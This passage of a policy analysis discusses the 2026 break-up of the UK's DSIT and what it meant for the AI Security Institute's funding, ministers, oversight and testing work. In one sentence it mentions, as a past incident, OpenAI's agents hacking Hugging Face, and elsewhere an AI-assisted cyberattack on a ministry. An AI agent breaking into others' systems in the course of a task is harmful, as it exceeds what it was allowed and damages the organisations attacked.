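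But the institute already had links to the prime minister before the move. Its chair reported partly to Downing Street from 2023, and for most of Burnham's first ten weeks its chief technology officer was also his AI adviser, as she had been Starmer's. The move replaced these personal connections with an official one. This is an improvement, because an official connection does not end when one person leaves, but it is a smaller improvement than the government's announcements imply.

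Thomas's support for OPMC does not clearly extend to the institute either. He wants the centre to do only what it alone can do, and he complains that the Cabinet Office has filled up with work that did not fit elsewhere. By that test, advising the prime minister about AI belongs at the centre, but a laboratory with more than 100 technical staff may not. Thomas also wants Burnham to abolish what is left of the Cabinet Office. If a prime minister did so, officials would have to decide again where to put the institute.

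### The case against breaking up DSIT

Thomas's colleague Heloise Dunlop thinks abolishing DSIT was a mistake. She argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital services. The AI minister now works across two ministries, and neither contains GDS, which includes the government's own AI developers. Dunlop also doubts that the centre will have more influence over the use of AI in public services, because GDS struggled to change other ministries when it was in the Cabinet Office.

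Her objection about fragmentation is strong for AI policy in general but weaker for the institute, which tests models and rarely needs GDS. The bigger issue for the institute is that its minister, Narayan, reports to two senior ministers, Haigh in one ministry and Jonathan Reynolds in the other. A peer in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled* wondered whether Narayan knew whom he reported to, "and in what order". If Reynolds wanted an AI company to invest in Britain while Haigh worried about its latest model, Narayan would have to answer to both.

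Some critics knew Narayan well and approved of him. Dom Hallas, head of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, called the end of DSIT "clearly a bad thing" but told City AM that Narayan could make up for it if anyone could. Because the arrangement depends so much on one minister, it could look much worse after the next reshuffle.

Reorganisation also costs money and time. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* put the direct cost of a new ministry at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. Diamond and Luthra cite an estimate that about a fifth of staff lose roughly 20% of their output for ten months or longer. At that rate the institute, with about 200 staff, would lose about seven person-years of work, or around 3% of its annual output. That loss is manageable overall, but it would be greater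 among directors, who spend far more time on a reorganisation than researchers do, and the institute had just changed its director.

Onwurah's committee had already concluded that the Government Digital Service's 2024 transfer to DSIT caused operational delays, as she pointed out in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator, said that people affected by that transfer received their new laptops only in the week Burnham announced the next one.

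The last objection is that nobody is left to prepare a law on AI. A bill needs officials to work out what it should do, consult companies, and instruct the lawyers who draft it. DSIT had been doing this work since 2024, and observers were not sure who had inherited it. Donna Phillips, of the Royal Statistical Society, understood that AI was going to the business ministry and so feared for the work on AI regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*. The fact sheet assigned AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and did not mention regulation.

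This objection is only partly convincing. DSIT had officials, lawyers and a technology secretary who wanted a bill, and the bill still stalled because ministers were reluctant to upset Washington. The government's specialist drafters have also long worked in the Cabinet Office. One of DSIT's bills, on the cyber security of essential services, survived the department's break-up, and Burnham's office promised in November to pass it. But Parliament was already considering that bill, whereas starting a new one requires a team that knows the subject, and Young notes that Narayan has lost the budget and staff of a dedicated ministry. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say which of his ministries would do the work.

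### What actually changed

The clearest evidence of disruption comes from Parliament. In early August, a fortnight after the announcement, ministers had still not confirmed where each team would go or what each minister would cover. In a letter reported by Civil Service World, Onwurah told the three ministries' secretaries of state that this concerned both her committee and thousands of civil servants. The timing was also bad, because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and she said somebody needed to be accountable for that incident. Narayan gave Parliament his account of it on 7 September, as soon as the summer recess ended.

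Liam Byrne also waited almost two months for the institute to confirm his committee's request for a meeting. The institute changed its director that August, so the break-up may not have caused the delay.

There is much less evidence of disruption to the institute's tests. Before the decision, the Startup Coalition and techUK, another industry group, warned that it would slow the institute's work. Yet the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, about six weeks after losing its ministry. It then lost early access to new American models because of the White House, not the reorganisation. The move also cannot explain most of the year's changes in the institute's leadership. The chief scientist had apparently left before Burnham took office, and the chief technology officer gave up that post for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair. The government has not published figures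 on staff turnover since July, so a slower loss of researchers would not be visible yet.

The gains are just as hard to attribute to the move. The Budget's £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review, but neither figure shows how much the institute will receive. Ministers might have found the money even if the institute had stayed in DSIT, because a serious cyberattack on the benefits ministry that autumn, probably carried out with the help of AI, had made the threat hard to ignore.

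The institute's budget has been difficult to follow through the change. On 22 July Byrne wrote to ask for detailed figures on the money and liabilities that the business ministry had taken over, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026). Even a full reply would probably have left out the institute, because it had gone to the Cabinet Office. Parliament should get its first formal look at the transfer in early 2027, when ministries normally present revised spending plans.

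The institute has gained more of the prime minister's attention. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham as its directors in November, and he used their letter the next day. He then gave the institute more work, saying it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami and open its expertise to other countries. Burnham enlarged the institute's role in a press release, much as Kyle had taken subjects away from it in a speech. Neither had to show that the institute had enough staff for the job. Most people there would probably prefer the larger role, but like Kyle's change, it takes up researchers' time.

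### Would an arm's-length body have done better?

When DSIT was broken up, ARIA moved to the business ministry, its third sponsor since it opened in January 2023. Its board, budget powers and legal duties stayed the same because they come from its Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that, after DSIT closed, nobody yet knew which ministry would sponsor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The Office could still investigate companies because its powers come from Parliament, whereas a directorate with no ministry would have had nobody to pay its staff.

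ARIA still ran into trouble despite having its own statute. In August, weeks after the break-up, officials accepted Matt Clifford's plan to remain its chair while working for Anthropic. There is no proof that a more settled ministry would have been stricter, but an arm's-length body still needs an attentive sponsor when its chair has a conflict of interest. The break-up also confused MPs. Onwurah put her questions about ARIA to Narayan in the same House of Commons letter as her questions about AI safety, but the science minister in the business ministry answered them.

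The events of July 2026 alone suggest that an arm's-length institute would have been only slightly better off. It would have kept its own accounts and had a board to answer Byrne's request, but the real institute kept its researchers and continued testing without either. Ministers wanted the institute to succeed, and a statute would have helped more if they had not.

The renaming of 2025 is a better test, because Kyle wanted to change the institute's purpose. Under an Act like ARIA's, he could still have given his speech in Munich, but he would have needed Parliament's help to change the name and the agreement of the institute's board to stop work on bias. The board might well have agreed, but it would have had to give its reasons.
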